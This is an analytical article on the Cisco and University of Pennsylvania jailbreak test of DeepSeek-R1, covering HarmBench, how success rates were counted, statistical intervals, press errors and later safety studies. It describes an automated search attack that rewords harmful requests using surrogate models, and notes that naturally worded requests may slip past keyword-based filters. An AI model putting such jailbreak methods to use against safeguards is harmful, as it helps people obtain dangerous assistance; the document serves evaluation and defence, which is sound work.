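# The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania jailbreak test of DeepSeek-R1

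## The January 2025 test and how it counted a success

On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that an automated attack had got DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, to help with all 50 harmful tasks they tried. The attack succeeded on 26% to 96% of the tasks against five other models, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

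### The model and the tasks

The startup DeepSeek had released R1 earlier that month. The model drew attention because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, reportedly after only about $6 million of training. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. But R1, unlike o1, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Illusory Safety*, 2025).

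Developers of chat models usually add some refusal training, which teaches the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. DeepSeek did this too, at least to a degree. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training that starts with reasoning and ends with a second stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward), partly meant to make the model less harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help despite such training. DeepSeek had tried to build in this protection, contrary to one reader's complaint under Cisco's post that an open model "has no jail to break", and the test was a way to find out how well it worked.

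Such a test needs a fixed list of things that a model ought to refuse. Cisco took its list from HarmBench, a public set of harmful tasks that comes with a grading model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, boiled them down to one summary with the help of GPT-4, and then wrote by hand requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They cut or changed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. (Encryption code is their example: a ransomware gang wants it, but so does any security programmer.)

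The result was 510 tasks, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. They cover seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. Of the text-only tasks, 200 are "standard", meaning a single request that needs no background. Another 100 come with a passage of context, and the remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text.

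A standard HarmBench task is a plain request, such as one for a program that secretly records what someone types. Any tricks come from the attacker, and much of the confusion about the Cisco result comes from overlooking this.

### How the team set up the test

Cisco names six participants: Yaron Singer, Amin Karbasi, Paul Kassianik, Mahdi Sabbaghi, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. They came from the university and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems, and at the end of the post's summary it recommends that businesses use third-party "guardrails" (external filters that check a model's inputs and outputs). This commercial interest is some reason to read the post's descriptive language with care, but no reason to doubt the count.

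The team drew 50 tasks uniformly at random from HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each task against every target model.

The researchers set the target models to temperature 0. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next ones, and the temperature controls how random that choice is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, so the same input should produce the same answer every time. Cisco called this the most conservative setting and chose it partly to make the results reproducible. It also means that an attacker has to change the wording of a message to get a different answer.

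Temperature 0 cannot have applied to every model, however. Three days after the post, most of the same people released a paper on the method, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). It reports that OpenAI's o1 did not allow temperature 0 at the time, and that the content filter on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved randomly even at that setting. For both models, the researchers sent a blocked message up to three times before counting the block as a refusal.

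The team used automatic refusal detection to decide whether an attack had worked, then had people verify the jailbreaks. Cisco put the total cost of the assessment at under $50, or less than a dollar per task. That presumably covers computing but not the human reviewers' time.

Cisco writes in the post's summary that the 50 tasks covered six categories of harm, and in the section on method that HarmBench has seven. Sabbaghi and colleagues drew their 50 tasks only from HarmBench's standard tasks, and HarmBench keeps its copyright tasks in a separate group. This very likely explains the difference, since six categories remain without copyright, the same number as in the paper's own breakdown by type of harm. Cisco does not mention the restriction to standard tasks in the post, so this explanation is an inference.

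The restriction excluded tasks with a passage of context as well as the copyright ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeed considerably more often on tasks with context than on other kinds. If anything, the sample was therefore somewhat easier for the target models than one drawn from all 400 text tasks except the copyright ones.

### What the attack does with a single task

The attack works by search. An attacker model, a language model without safeguards of its own, writes a batch of differently worded candidate messages for one task. Each candidate then gets a score that estimates how close it comes to making a model comply. The program compares the better candidates with the worse ones to guide the next batch.

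To compute the score, the program has to read a model's internal probabilities, and companies such as OpenAI do not give full access to those. The team therefore scored the candidates on three open models, called surrogates, that stood in for the target. At the end they sent the target every candidate from every round, not only the best-scoring one. This helped a good deal, because a wording that scores well on a surrogate may fail on the target while a lower-scoring one gets through.

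Sabbaghi and colleagues scored candidates on the surrogates, even though R1's parameters were public and they could in principle have used R1 itself. The messages that broke R1 were therefore tuned only to other models.

Cisco's post does not say how many tries the attacker got, and one reader asked below it for the detailed procedure. The paper's standard setting is 15 rounds of 16 candidates, or up to 240 tries per task and 12,000 for a set of 50 tasks. The January test probably worked in much the same way, since Cisco (2025), in a February roundup of security research, described the paper as work that "expands on" the post. But the budget may not have been identical, because o1-preview's score differs between the post and the paper. A full run against all six models would also take 72,000 messages. At a total cost of $50, each message would cost less than a tenth of a cent, which is hard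 to believe for a model like o1-preview. Either the program stopped early on most tasks, the January test was smaller, or the $50 figure leaves something out.

An attacker would often need far fewer than 240 tries. Sabbaghi and colleagues counted an average of 48 queries per success against five smaller open models. They give no such figure for R1, so a reader cannot tell how many wordings a successful attack on it typically took.

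The number of rounds allowed still affects the score. When the team attacked Meta's Llama-2-7B, 37% of the successes came only after the third round. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks, the figure was 57%. If the team had stopped after three rounds, both models would have looked considerably safer.

### One answer is enough

Cisco's measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, which it defines as the percentage of tasks for which the attack found a jailbreak:

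ASR = (tasks with at least one working jailbreak) ÷ (all tasks tried)

A task counts as fully broken even if a model refuses 239 wordings of it and answers only the 240th. A model that does this on all 50 tasks has refused 11,950 of 12,000 messages, but its attack success rate (ASR) is 100%, the same as that of a model that answers all 12,000. A third model that answers every wording of 25 tasks and refuses every wording of the other 25 gets a better score, 50%, even though it has given 6,000 harmful answers and the first model gave 50.

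In the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues instead define the ASR on a task as the share of test messages that succeed, so the first model in the example would get about 0.4%. Two teams can therefore report very different ASRs for the same tasks, even when they judge every answer the same way.

Cisco's way of counting makes sense for its purpose. Someone who wants instructions for a crime needs to get them only once, and will not be put off by 239 refusals if a program is sending the prompts. Against a determined attacker with a tool like this, R1's safeguards failed on every task in the sample. The ASR is much less useful for estimating how often R1 would help a person who simply types in a harmful request, because it leaves out the refusals that came before a success.

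The best-known sentence in the post is that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Whether this is true depends on what "prompt" means. Cisco uses the word for the entries in HarmBench, and in that sense the claim is true, because at least one wording of each of the 50 entries got through. But most readers will take a prompt to be a message sent to the model, and so take the sentence to mean that R1 never refused anything. The test did not show that, and could not have shown it with this measure. Later tests separately examined how R1 responds to direct requests without a jailbreak.

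The press mostly used the second meaning. In the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote that the researchers had "bombarded" R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts, or trick questions. This confuses HarmBench's plain requests with the tricks used to get R1 to answer them, and it reduces a search that may have involved thousands of messages to 50. Dyos also wrote that o1-preview gave harmful responses 26% of the time, but the 26% is a share of tasks.

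Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* reported that R1 faced "50 separate attacks" and that all 50 attempts succeeded. This is defensible if an "attack" means the whole search on one task, but few readers would guess that meaning. SecurityWeek correctly described the method as an algorithm that Cisco ran on 50 HarmBench prompts, but then reported that all the jailbreak attempts had succeeded. It also listed copyright among the categories, which is right for HarmBench but probably wrong for the sample. The phrase about not blocking a single prompt then spread to policy writing, including *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* from CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

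These versions misstate both the attacker's effort and the model's behaviour. Fifty stock tricks that all worked the first time would suggest that the model never refuses, but a search that rewords a prompt until it works can also defeat a model that refuses most prompts.

### What counted as a harmful answer

The test's result depends on being able to tell a working jailbreak from a failed one. Cisco writes in its post that every HarmBench prompt in the test obtained "an affirmative answer". This is a loose standard, because a model can begin by agreeing and then produce something vague, harmless or off-topic.

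Automatic refusal detection has the same weakness, since it looks for signs of refusal and counts any other answer as a success. Mazeika and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human judgments. The grader from AdvBench, an older set of harmful tasks, mainly looks for refusals and agreed with people about 70% of the time. HarmBench's own grading model agreed with them 93% of the time. When the researchers gave the graders random harmless paragraphs, the AdvBench grader classified only 28% of them correctly.

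Cisco does not say which detector it used. The additional human check should have caught most errors of this kind, because a person will not call a harmless paragraph a jailbreak. But Cisco does not say how many people read the answers or what rules they followed.

The paper explains much more clearly how it counted successes. Sabbaghi and colleagues used the HarmBench grading model as the judge, with slightly altered instructions. These required an answer to address the harmful task directly and in detail, and vague or very short answers failed. Because the judge sometimes flags harmless answers, three experts in jailbreaking then read every answer it had marked as a success, without knowing which attack method had produced it. An answer counted only if all three agreed.

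R1's score is also 100% in the paper, so the headline figure does not seem to depend on the post's looser standard. This is probably the best reason to trust the figure.

Even the stricter standard does not require that the harmful answer would work. Faulty code counts as a success if the model was clearly trying to write what the attacker wanted. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its skill, because a model that tries to help and fails has still not refused. The answer also doesn't have to give the attacker anything new. HarmBench's standard tasks are partly modelled on those in AdvBench, and one of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 AdvBench tasks and could find them for half.

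## The scores compared, and what fifty tasks can show

R1 did worst of the six models in Cisco's test, but two of the others came close. Cisco gives only R1's score in the text of its post and shows the rest in images.

| Target model | Developer | Attack success rate | Tasks broken, of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 | 86.3–99.5% |
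| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 | 14.6–40.3% |

Press reports each confirm some of the figures. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives attack success rates of 36% for Claude and 26% for o1. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, gives 96% for Llama. The CSIS article includes the numbers for GPT-4o and Gemini but reverses their meaning. It reports that GPT-4o "blocked" 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those are the shares of tasks on which the attack succeeded. GPT-4o blocked the attack on 14% of the tasks and Gemini on 36%.

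This mistake matters because CSIS goes on to argue that DeepSeek allows things that Western models "still largely prevent", and to call for a US ban, partly on other grounds such as Chinese data law. In Cisco's test, GPT-4o blocked very few of the attacks. Techzine also made the gap look wider than it was by writing that only Llama came close to R1. CX Today described the chart more accurately, saying that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o but was a long way behind the rest.

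### How much fifty tasks can settle

Another 50 tasks from HarmBench might have given somewhat different scores. The intervals in the table, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method, account for this sampling variation. Each interval contains the underlying success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

For R1, the lower end is the solution to p^50 = 0.025, or p ≈ 0.929. A model that complies with 92.9% of such tasks would still comply with all 50 in about one sample out of 40, and a model with a lower rate would do so less often. The 100% score therefore supports a true rate of at least about 93%. The range is a little narrower if the team drew from HarmBench's 200 standard tasks, as it did for its paper. In that case R1 could have resisted at most about 12 of the 200.

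The breakdown by type of harm rests on much less data. Fifty tasks across six categories is about eight per category, and eight successes out of eight are consistent with any underlying success rate from 63% up. In their own breakdown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found Claude the most resistant model in every category except computer intrusion, where o1-preview and Gemini did better. With so few tasks per category, one or two could easily produce that exception.

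Comparing two models on the tasks where their results differed is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. Cisco's description implies that all six models faced the same 50 tasks. This comparison normally requires each model's result on every task, but R1 failed all 50, so it did worse than another model on every task that model resisted.

A sign test then gives the probability, p, of a split this lopsided if each differing task were equally likely to go either way. If all k differing tasks fall on one side, p = 2 × (1/2)^k.

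- Llama differed from R1 on 2 tasks, which gives p = 0.5. This is no evidence at all that R1 is the weaker model.
- GPT-4o differed on 7, which gives p ≈ 0.016. This is moderate evidence, and it would miss the stricter threshold of 0.01 that a statistician might set for five comparisons at once.
- Gemini differed on 18, which gives p below 0.00001, and the values for Claude and o1-preview are smaller still.

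If each model had instead faced its own random sample, the results for Llama and GPT-4o would barely change (p ≈ 0.49 and 0.012).

The difference between the two best models is also not statistically significant. Claude was jailbroken on five more tasks than o1-preview. Even if those five were the only tasks on which they differed, p would be 0.06.

### The same models in the team's paper

Sabbaghi and colleagues reported much fuller results in their paper, later presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. When the attack scores its candidates on all three surrogates together, it succeeds 100% of the time against R1, 96% against Llama, 86% against GPT-4o, 64% against Gemini and 36% against Claude. All five figures are identical to Cisco's. These matches suggest that the post and the paper mostly report the same runs, in which case the paper does not independently confirm Cisco's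 results.

The exception is o1-preview, which scores 26% (13 of 50 tasks) in the post and 56% (28 of 50) in the paper. None of the paper's nine results for o1-preview is 26%; the nearest are 24% and 30%. The reason for the difference is unknown, and neither the February version of the paper nor the ICML version explains it where it discusses the model's score. The choice of tasks is unlikely to account for it, since the interval for 28 out of 50 runs from 41.3% to 70.0% and does not overlap with the interval for 13 out of 50.

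The uncertainty about this number matters because o1 is the model Cisco contrasts with R1. Cisco's post says that o1 "blocks a majority of adversarial attacks". By the paper's count, o1-preview blocked the attacks on only 22 of 50 tasks, and Claude replaces it as the most resistant of the six models. R1 still does far worse than o1-preview. A difference of 22 tasks, all in o1-preview's favor, would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

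### How the scores move with the attack

The same table shows how much the ASR depends on the attacker. The team also tried two older methods, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting its message in response to the target's answers. TAP turns this into a branching search and drops attempts that stray from the original request. The team ran its own method in several forms, some sending the target only the most promising message and others sending every message from the search.

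| Target model | PAIR | TAP | New attack, one message | New attack, all messages, one surrogate | New attack, all messages, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92% | 90% | 34–56% | 84–96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 28–42% | 78–94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 12–18% | 54–66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 2–4% | 10–18% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 10–14% | 6–30% | 56% |

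(The ranges cover the three surrogate models that the team used one at a time.)

The attack success rate against Claude rises from 20% under PAIR to 36% under the strongest form of the new attack, and against o1-preview from 16% to 56%. Llama is vulnerable to nearly every attack except the single-message form. The rate against GPT-4o is slightly higher under the older TAP than in Cisco's headline figure, and higher still, at 94%, when the new attack uses Llama-2 as its only surrogate. If Cisco had reported that 94%, GPT-4o would have differed from R1 on three tasks, and the sign test would give p = 0.25. The modest evidence that R1 is weaker than GPT-4o therefore depends on which form of the attack is used for the comparison.

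The attacker model also affects the score. Against the small model Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded on 20% of tasks when Vicuna-13B wrote the messages and on 66% when the stronger Mixtral did. But a stronger attacker doesn't always help. For the ICML version, the team had R1 write the messages for PAIR, and the attack succeeded on just 16% of tasks against each of Claude and o1-preview.

The table does not include R1 as a target. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran only the three-surrogate form of the new attack on it, citing a lack of time and resources. We therefore can't tell from R1's 100% alone whether it resembles Llama, which almost any method can break, or has some resistance that this particular search gets around. R2D2, an open model specially trained against attacks that add strings of gibberish to a request, does have such resistance. One of those attacks, GCG, broke it on 0% of tasks, while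 the new attack broke it on 100%.

A weaker attack would also have been more useful for ranking R1 against Llama. The attack succeeded on 100% of tasks against R1 and 96% against Llama, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Its single-message form succeeded against Llama on about half the tasks at most, so if R1 were clearly weaker, its score would have been noticeably higher.

### What else the intervals leave out

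The 95% intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and treat the attack, the type of task and the judge as fixed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. It also argues that many published comparisons of jailbreak results fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

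Their main example is a study that gave a new jailbreak method a score of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each task, and the older one had a single try. A message that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. To see how much repetition alone can do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, with no jailbreak. They succeeded on 83% of the tasks. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

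Cisco's test meets this standard fairly well, because every model faced the same search and the same rule for counting a success. R1's 100% is harder to compare with figures from elsewhere. Capacity Media, for instance, followed Cisco's scores with a finding by the security firm Enkrypt AI that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. The ratio is just under 4 in Cisco's post, and just under 2 with the paper's score for o1-preview. These numbers needn't contradict each other, since a ratio of ASRs shrinks as the attack gets stronger and both models approach 100%.

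Errors by the judge can also create a gap between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected score from one try per task is

expected ASR = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The expected scores are still 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks on one model as successes and to miss successful attacks on the other. In a similar real case, two automatic judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harmful compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

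Human experts read only the answers that the automatic judge had flagged as jailbreaks. Their check therefore guards the paper's scores against false positives, but not against jailbreaks that the judge missed. Such misses can only have lowered the other models' scores, because R1's was already at the maximum. The true gaps between R1 and the other models may be a little smaller than reported.

The type of task also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one test set for including "harmful" requests that no usage policy would reasonably forbid, such as tips for using adult dating apps. HarmBench is better in this respect, because its makers removed requests with common innocent uses. A more serious limit is that the DeepSeek-R1 test made each attempt in a single message. In its 2026 report *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco warns that benchmarks of this kind understate the risk from attackers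 who persist over a conversation. In its tests of 15 models, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time in single messages and 73% in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was 35 points lower in conversations. A ranking based on single messages may therefore not hold in longer exchanges.

### Whether the models competed on equal terms

The six models did not all have the same protection. The team ran Llama without Llama Guard, the companion filter Meta offers for it. OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini came with content filters that could block an answer. Cisco does not explain in the post how it ran R1, and one reader asked which size of the model it had used but got no answer.

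A filter can greatly change a score. The attack that succeeded on every task against R1 succeeded on only one task in 50 against Cygnet, a variant of Llama 3 with a strict safety filter. Whether the filter should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An attacker who uses OpenAI's service has to get past the filter, so it belongs in the test. Someone who downloads Llama or R1 can leave the filter off, so the model should be tested without one. But if the question is how well each company trained its model to refuse, the scores for o1-preview and Gemini combine the effects of training and filtering, and comparing them with R1's makes their training look better than it is.

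The retries had the opposite effect. Sending blocked messages to o1-preview and Gemini up to three times allows as many as 720 messages per task instead of 240, and each repeat gave the attacker another chance. If the January test followed the same rules, the retries probably made both models look slightly weaker than they would have on equal terms, so they can't explain why R1 came last.

Several people pointed out that Llama had done nearly as badly as R1. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president for AI products, replied in WIRED that o1 is the right comparison because it is also a reasoning model. This makes sense if the question is whether a reasoning model can be hard to jailbreak, and o1-preview is decent evidence that one can be harder to jailbreak than R1. It is a less convincing reason to set Llama aside, because an attacker who wants harmful instructions has no reason to care whether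 a model reasons first, and a business choosing between models it can run itself would be comparing R1 with Llama. Sampath's comparison also relies most on the least certain score in the table.

### Readers' objections and Cisco's interest

Readers raised some of these points in the comments on Cisco's post. One wrote that the graphic "clearly shows" Llama and GPT-4o doing little better than DeepSeek-R1, which is right about Llama and partly right about GPT-4o. Others asked for example outputs, a reproducible procedure, and a breakdown by type of attack.

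Much of this is in the paper. Sabbaghi and colleagues published their code, the instructions for the judge and the attacker model, the search settings, and some sample jailbreaks, including one that worked on o1-preview. They broke the scores down by attack for every model in Cisco's table except R1. The paper covers R1, the model most readers were asking about, in one short paragraph.

Another reader called the post a "corporate agenda" to run down DeepSeek. Cisco did have something to gain, since the post recommends the kind of filter that Cisco sells. The post also describes the test method as similar to the one in AI Defense, which made it a demonstration of Cisco's own product. The paper has ties to Cisco too. Sabbaghi did most of the work as an intern at Robust Intelligence, which helped fund him, as did a US National Science Foundation institute.

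Cisco sells filters, so it benefits when any model looks unsafe, whether Chinese or American, and it published bad scores for Meta and OpenAI in the same chart. Its commercial interest shows more in its wording. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", though for Llama that meant resisting two tasks out of 50.

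## Later tests of DeepSeek-R1 and the claim about cheap training

Researchers who tested R1 later in 2025 mostly agreed with Cisco that it was easy to jailbreak, though they did not always find it weaker than its rivals. They also found that R1 refuses many undisguised harmful requests. Cisco's suggestion that cheap training may have weakened the model's safeguards has much less support.

Not all of these studies tested the same model. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released an update of it, called R1-0528, in May 2025. DeepSeek also released "distilled" models, which are smaller existing models, such as Meta's Llama, that it trained further on R1's output. These reason in R1's style, but their scores are weak evidence about R1 because they started out as different models.

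### Direct requests

The most useful test of direct requests used HarmBench, as Cisco had. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the full R1 200 HarmBench tasks with no jailbreak and had Llama Guard judge the answers. R1 answered 30% of them harmfully, so people who took Cisco's result to mean that R1 never refuses were wrong. The tasks cover every text category except copyright, so they are very likely the same 200 standard tasks from which the Cisco team drew its 50. If so, R1 would have given no harmful answer on about 35 of Cisco's 50 tasks when asked directly.

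Still, 30% is a high rate. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B answered 13.5% of the same 200 requests harmfully, and Google's Gemma-2-9B answered 0.5%. R1's rate was 5% for harassment, 46% for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and 59% for misinformation.

Other teams got quite different rates, partly because they defined harm differently. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,100 questions from a Chinese standard for generative AI and put them to the full R1 in Chinese and English. Depending on the category, 15% to 28% of R1's answers were unsafe in Chinese and 54% to 69% in English. One category, violations of "core socialist values", covers subversion of the regime as well as the promotion of terrorism, so some "unsafe" answers would be unobjectionable elsewhere. But the highest English rate was for commercial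 misconduct. Since the questions were the same in both languages, the gap suggests that R1's safeguards work much better in Chinese.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested the full R1 only in Chinese. It found that R1 refused 68% of risky questions and gave harmful answers to none. This differs widely from Ying and colleagues' 15% to 28%, even though both teams worked from the same government standard.

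R1 did worst on cybersecurity. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the full R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. Two of the researchers work at Cisco, which also helped fund the study. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies, R1 responded safely 52% of the time and o3-mini 70%. For requests for help with cyberattacks, the figures were 7% and 81%. The team also told each model to trick a simulated victim in 200 conversations. R1 tried in every conversation, and o3-mini in 5% of them.

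### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks worked well on R1 in all of these studies, but they often worked about as well on other models. Marjanović and colleagues showed R1 four published jailbreaks and had it write new ones. These raised R1's rate of harmful answers from 30% to 72.5%, but they also raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B to 76% and the rate for Gemma, which had refused almost everything, to 73%. R1's rate differed clearly from the other two only on direct requests, without a jailbreak.

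Zhou and colleagues used 810 prompts from an existing collection of jailbreaks. These succeeded 74% of the time against R1, 82% against Llama 3.3 70B and 57% against o3-mini. This roughly matches Cisco's ranking, in which R1 was close to Llama and much easier to jailbreak than an OpenAI reasoning model. Both teams' rates for R1 are lower than Cisco's 100%, as one would expect when nobody keeps rewording the prompts until they work.

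Murphy and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the full R1 in February 2025 and judged it "somewhat less robust" than GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the differences varied a lot by jailbreak. Most of their work was about how further training can remove the safeguards from both a distilled R1 and its rivals.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reported a far wider gap. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. The summary doesn't include the number of requests or a separate figure for the original R1, but it lists R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, including the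 original R1.

The US models in this test were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. All are newer than the US models in Cisco's test, so part of the gap may come from progress at OpenAI and Anthropic. The test conditions may also have differed. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights rather than through the companies' services. That can be true only of the open-weight models, since nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Those two presumably kept whatever filters their makers run, while R1-0528 had none. Filters probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model.

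CAISI's announcement also had a political purpose, and quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Like Cisco's commercial interest, that purpose is a reason to be wary of the wording more than of the numbers.

### Two studies that did not repeat the test

A post from the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, describes its author's experiment as an attempt to validate Cisco's findings by replicating the method. The author wrote questions about Chinese politics by hand, in Korean, starting with direct ones, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. The author then led R1 step by step towards criticism of the government, and R1 eventually described repression in Xinjiang in detail.

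This is interesting evidence about censorship, but it is not a replication of Cisco's test. Cisco tested whether R1 would help with things like cybercrime and weapons, and an accurate account of repression is not harmful in that sense. The author used no HarmBench tasks, automated search or scoring. They also tested no other model, so the post has no evidence for its conclusion that R1 is "more vulnerable" than other AI platforms. The author ran the experiment on 25 and 27 January, before Cisco published its result on the 31st.

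Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, used HarmBench and several standard attacks. They present R1 as the model that needs study, but they tested only distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Direct requests to these models succeeded 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 Turbo. The result matters to anyone who runs the small models, but it neither confirms nor contradicts Cisco's score for the full model.

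### The downloaded model and the hosted service

DeepSeek published its own safety tests in a revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. They are the best evidence on how much R1's safety depends on whether someone uses DeepSeek's official service or downloads the model. The service adds an external filter, which the company calls a "risk control system", but people who download R1 get no filter unless they add one.

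The filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, along with a set of safety rules. The service then withdraws the answer if V3 flags it as breaking the rules.

DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers to all 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, it randomly combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

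| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The scores for other companies' models include any filters those companies use, so training may not explain the whole gap between R1's 85.9% and o1's 12.1%. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a better comparison because it is also an open-weight model. Jailbreaks worked on R1 almost three times as often as on Qwen2.5.

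The 85.9% figure is probably the strongest support for Cisco's result from any later test. It comes from R1's own developer, which had good reason to prefer a lower number. The test also used ready-made templates that were not tuned to individual questions, so jailbreaking R1 evidently does not require a long search.

The filtered score needs more caution. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions, although jailbreaks are meant to elicit more. The jailbreak templates may contain words that trigger the keyword check, and the safety rules also instruct V3 to watch for jailbreaks. A request reworded to sound natural, like those from Cisco's program, might not match any keyword and therefore never reach V3. The 4.3% figure is also a rate per message, so DeepSeek's test does not show that its service would resist a search with hundreds of tries, like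 Cisco's.

Filtering also has a price. R1 rejected 6% of the direct questions without the filter and 27% with it.

The written summary in DeepSeek's paper describes R1's safety more favourably than the test results justify. It says R1 performed "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. Only 6.6% of its answers to those questions were unsafe with the filter, but 28.9% were unsafe without it, more than for any other model in the comparison. The paper also rates the safety of R1 without the filter as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is about right for direct questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks.

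DeepSeek also ran HarmBench. R1 alone answered safely on 35% of the tasks, or 58% with its reasoning hidden. Adding the filter raised the 35% to 89%. DeepSeek blames the low score on copyright, because R1 will write out song lyrics on request. But copyright makes up only a quarter of HarmBench's text tasks, so if DeepSeek used them all, copyright tasks can explain at most 25 of the 65 percentage points R1 lost.

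Cisco's 100% attack success rate applies to the downloadable model. WIRED reported that the researchers ran R1 on local machines and not through DeepSeek's website or app, so their attack did not face the company's filter. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to their own users to add a similar filter, and Cisco gave much the same advice in its post.

### Whether cheap training was the cause

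Cisco's test could not show why R1 was so vulnerable to jailbreaks. It compared finished models from five companies, and those models differ in many ways besides the cost and method of their training. It did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, which is a reason to doubt that R1's cheap training methods caused its weakness.

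Later studies compared R1 with V3, a more closely matched model. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and gave only R1 special training in reasoning. The table shows the share of unsafe answers or successful attacks without DeepSeek's filter.

| Study | Type of test | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | Direct, HarmBench | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Direct, company's own questions | 25.2% | 17.6% |
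| Ying and colleagues | Direct, English | 54–69% | 9–21% |
| Ying and colleagues | Direct, Chinese | 15–28% | 5–14% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Direct, AIR-Bench | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 72.5% | 66.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Jailbreaks | 85.9% | 36.4% |
| Ying and colleagues | Jailbreaks | typically 80–95% | often 95–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 73.9% | 84.6% |

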